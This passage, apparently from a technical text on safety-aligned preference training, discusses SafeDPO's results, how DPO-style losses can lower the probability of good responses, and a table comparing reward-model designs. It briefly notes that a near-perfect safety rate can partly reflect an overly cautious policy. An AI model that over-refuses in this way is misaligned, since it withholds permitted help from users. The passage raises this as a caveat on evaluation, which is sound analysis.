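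In the version published in 2026, Kim and colleagues report much better safety with competitive helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF data, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their conference slides give a safety rate of nearly 100%, "at the cost of conservativeness". A policy can reach that rate partly by being too cautious, so the rate alone doesn't show that the policy has learned which responses raters consider unsafe.

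Another risk is that a loss based only on score differences can make good responses less likely. When Yuan and colleagues trained a Eurus policy with DPO, the gap between chosen and rejected solutions kept growing, but the score of the chosen solutions fell to −1.26. The policy had become less likely to write the correct solutions, and its average benchmark result dropped from 46.5 to 44.5. SafeDPO's loss also depends only on differences, so a safe response can lose probability as long as the unsafe one loses more. The loss doesn't determine which other responses gain that probability.

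SafeDPO also doesn't produce a safety score, so developers can't use it to filter responses after training, adjust a threshold or check calibration. To find out how safe the policy is, they have to label its responses or use a separate classifier.

The table compares these designs with equation 6.

| Design | Data | Meaning of zero | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation 6 | harm comparisons and safety labels | even odds of an "unsafe" label, if the two terms agree | one number has to fit judgments that may conflict |
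| Outside option | one choice per set, including "none" | equally likely to be picked or to lose to "none" | near-copies lower each other's scores, and rejected responses have no recorded order |
| Inferred labels | comparisons only | midpoint between winners and losers | mislabels one response in every both-safe or both-unsafe pair |
| Ratings, then comparisons | ratings, and comparisons with their strength | bottom of the rating scale after stage one, arbitrary after stage two | the second stage loses the scale |
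| Joint training | ratings and comparisons, possibly on different prompts | bottom of the scale for predicted ratings, arbitrary for the comparison score | the score trained on comparisons has no boundary |
| Two outputs, as in JRC | labels, and comparisons derived from them | even odds of a click | if used separately, the outputs can disagree about order |
| SafeDPO | helpfulness comparisons and safety labels | same probability as before training | no safety score, and no harm order between two unsafe responses |
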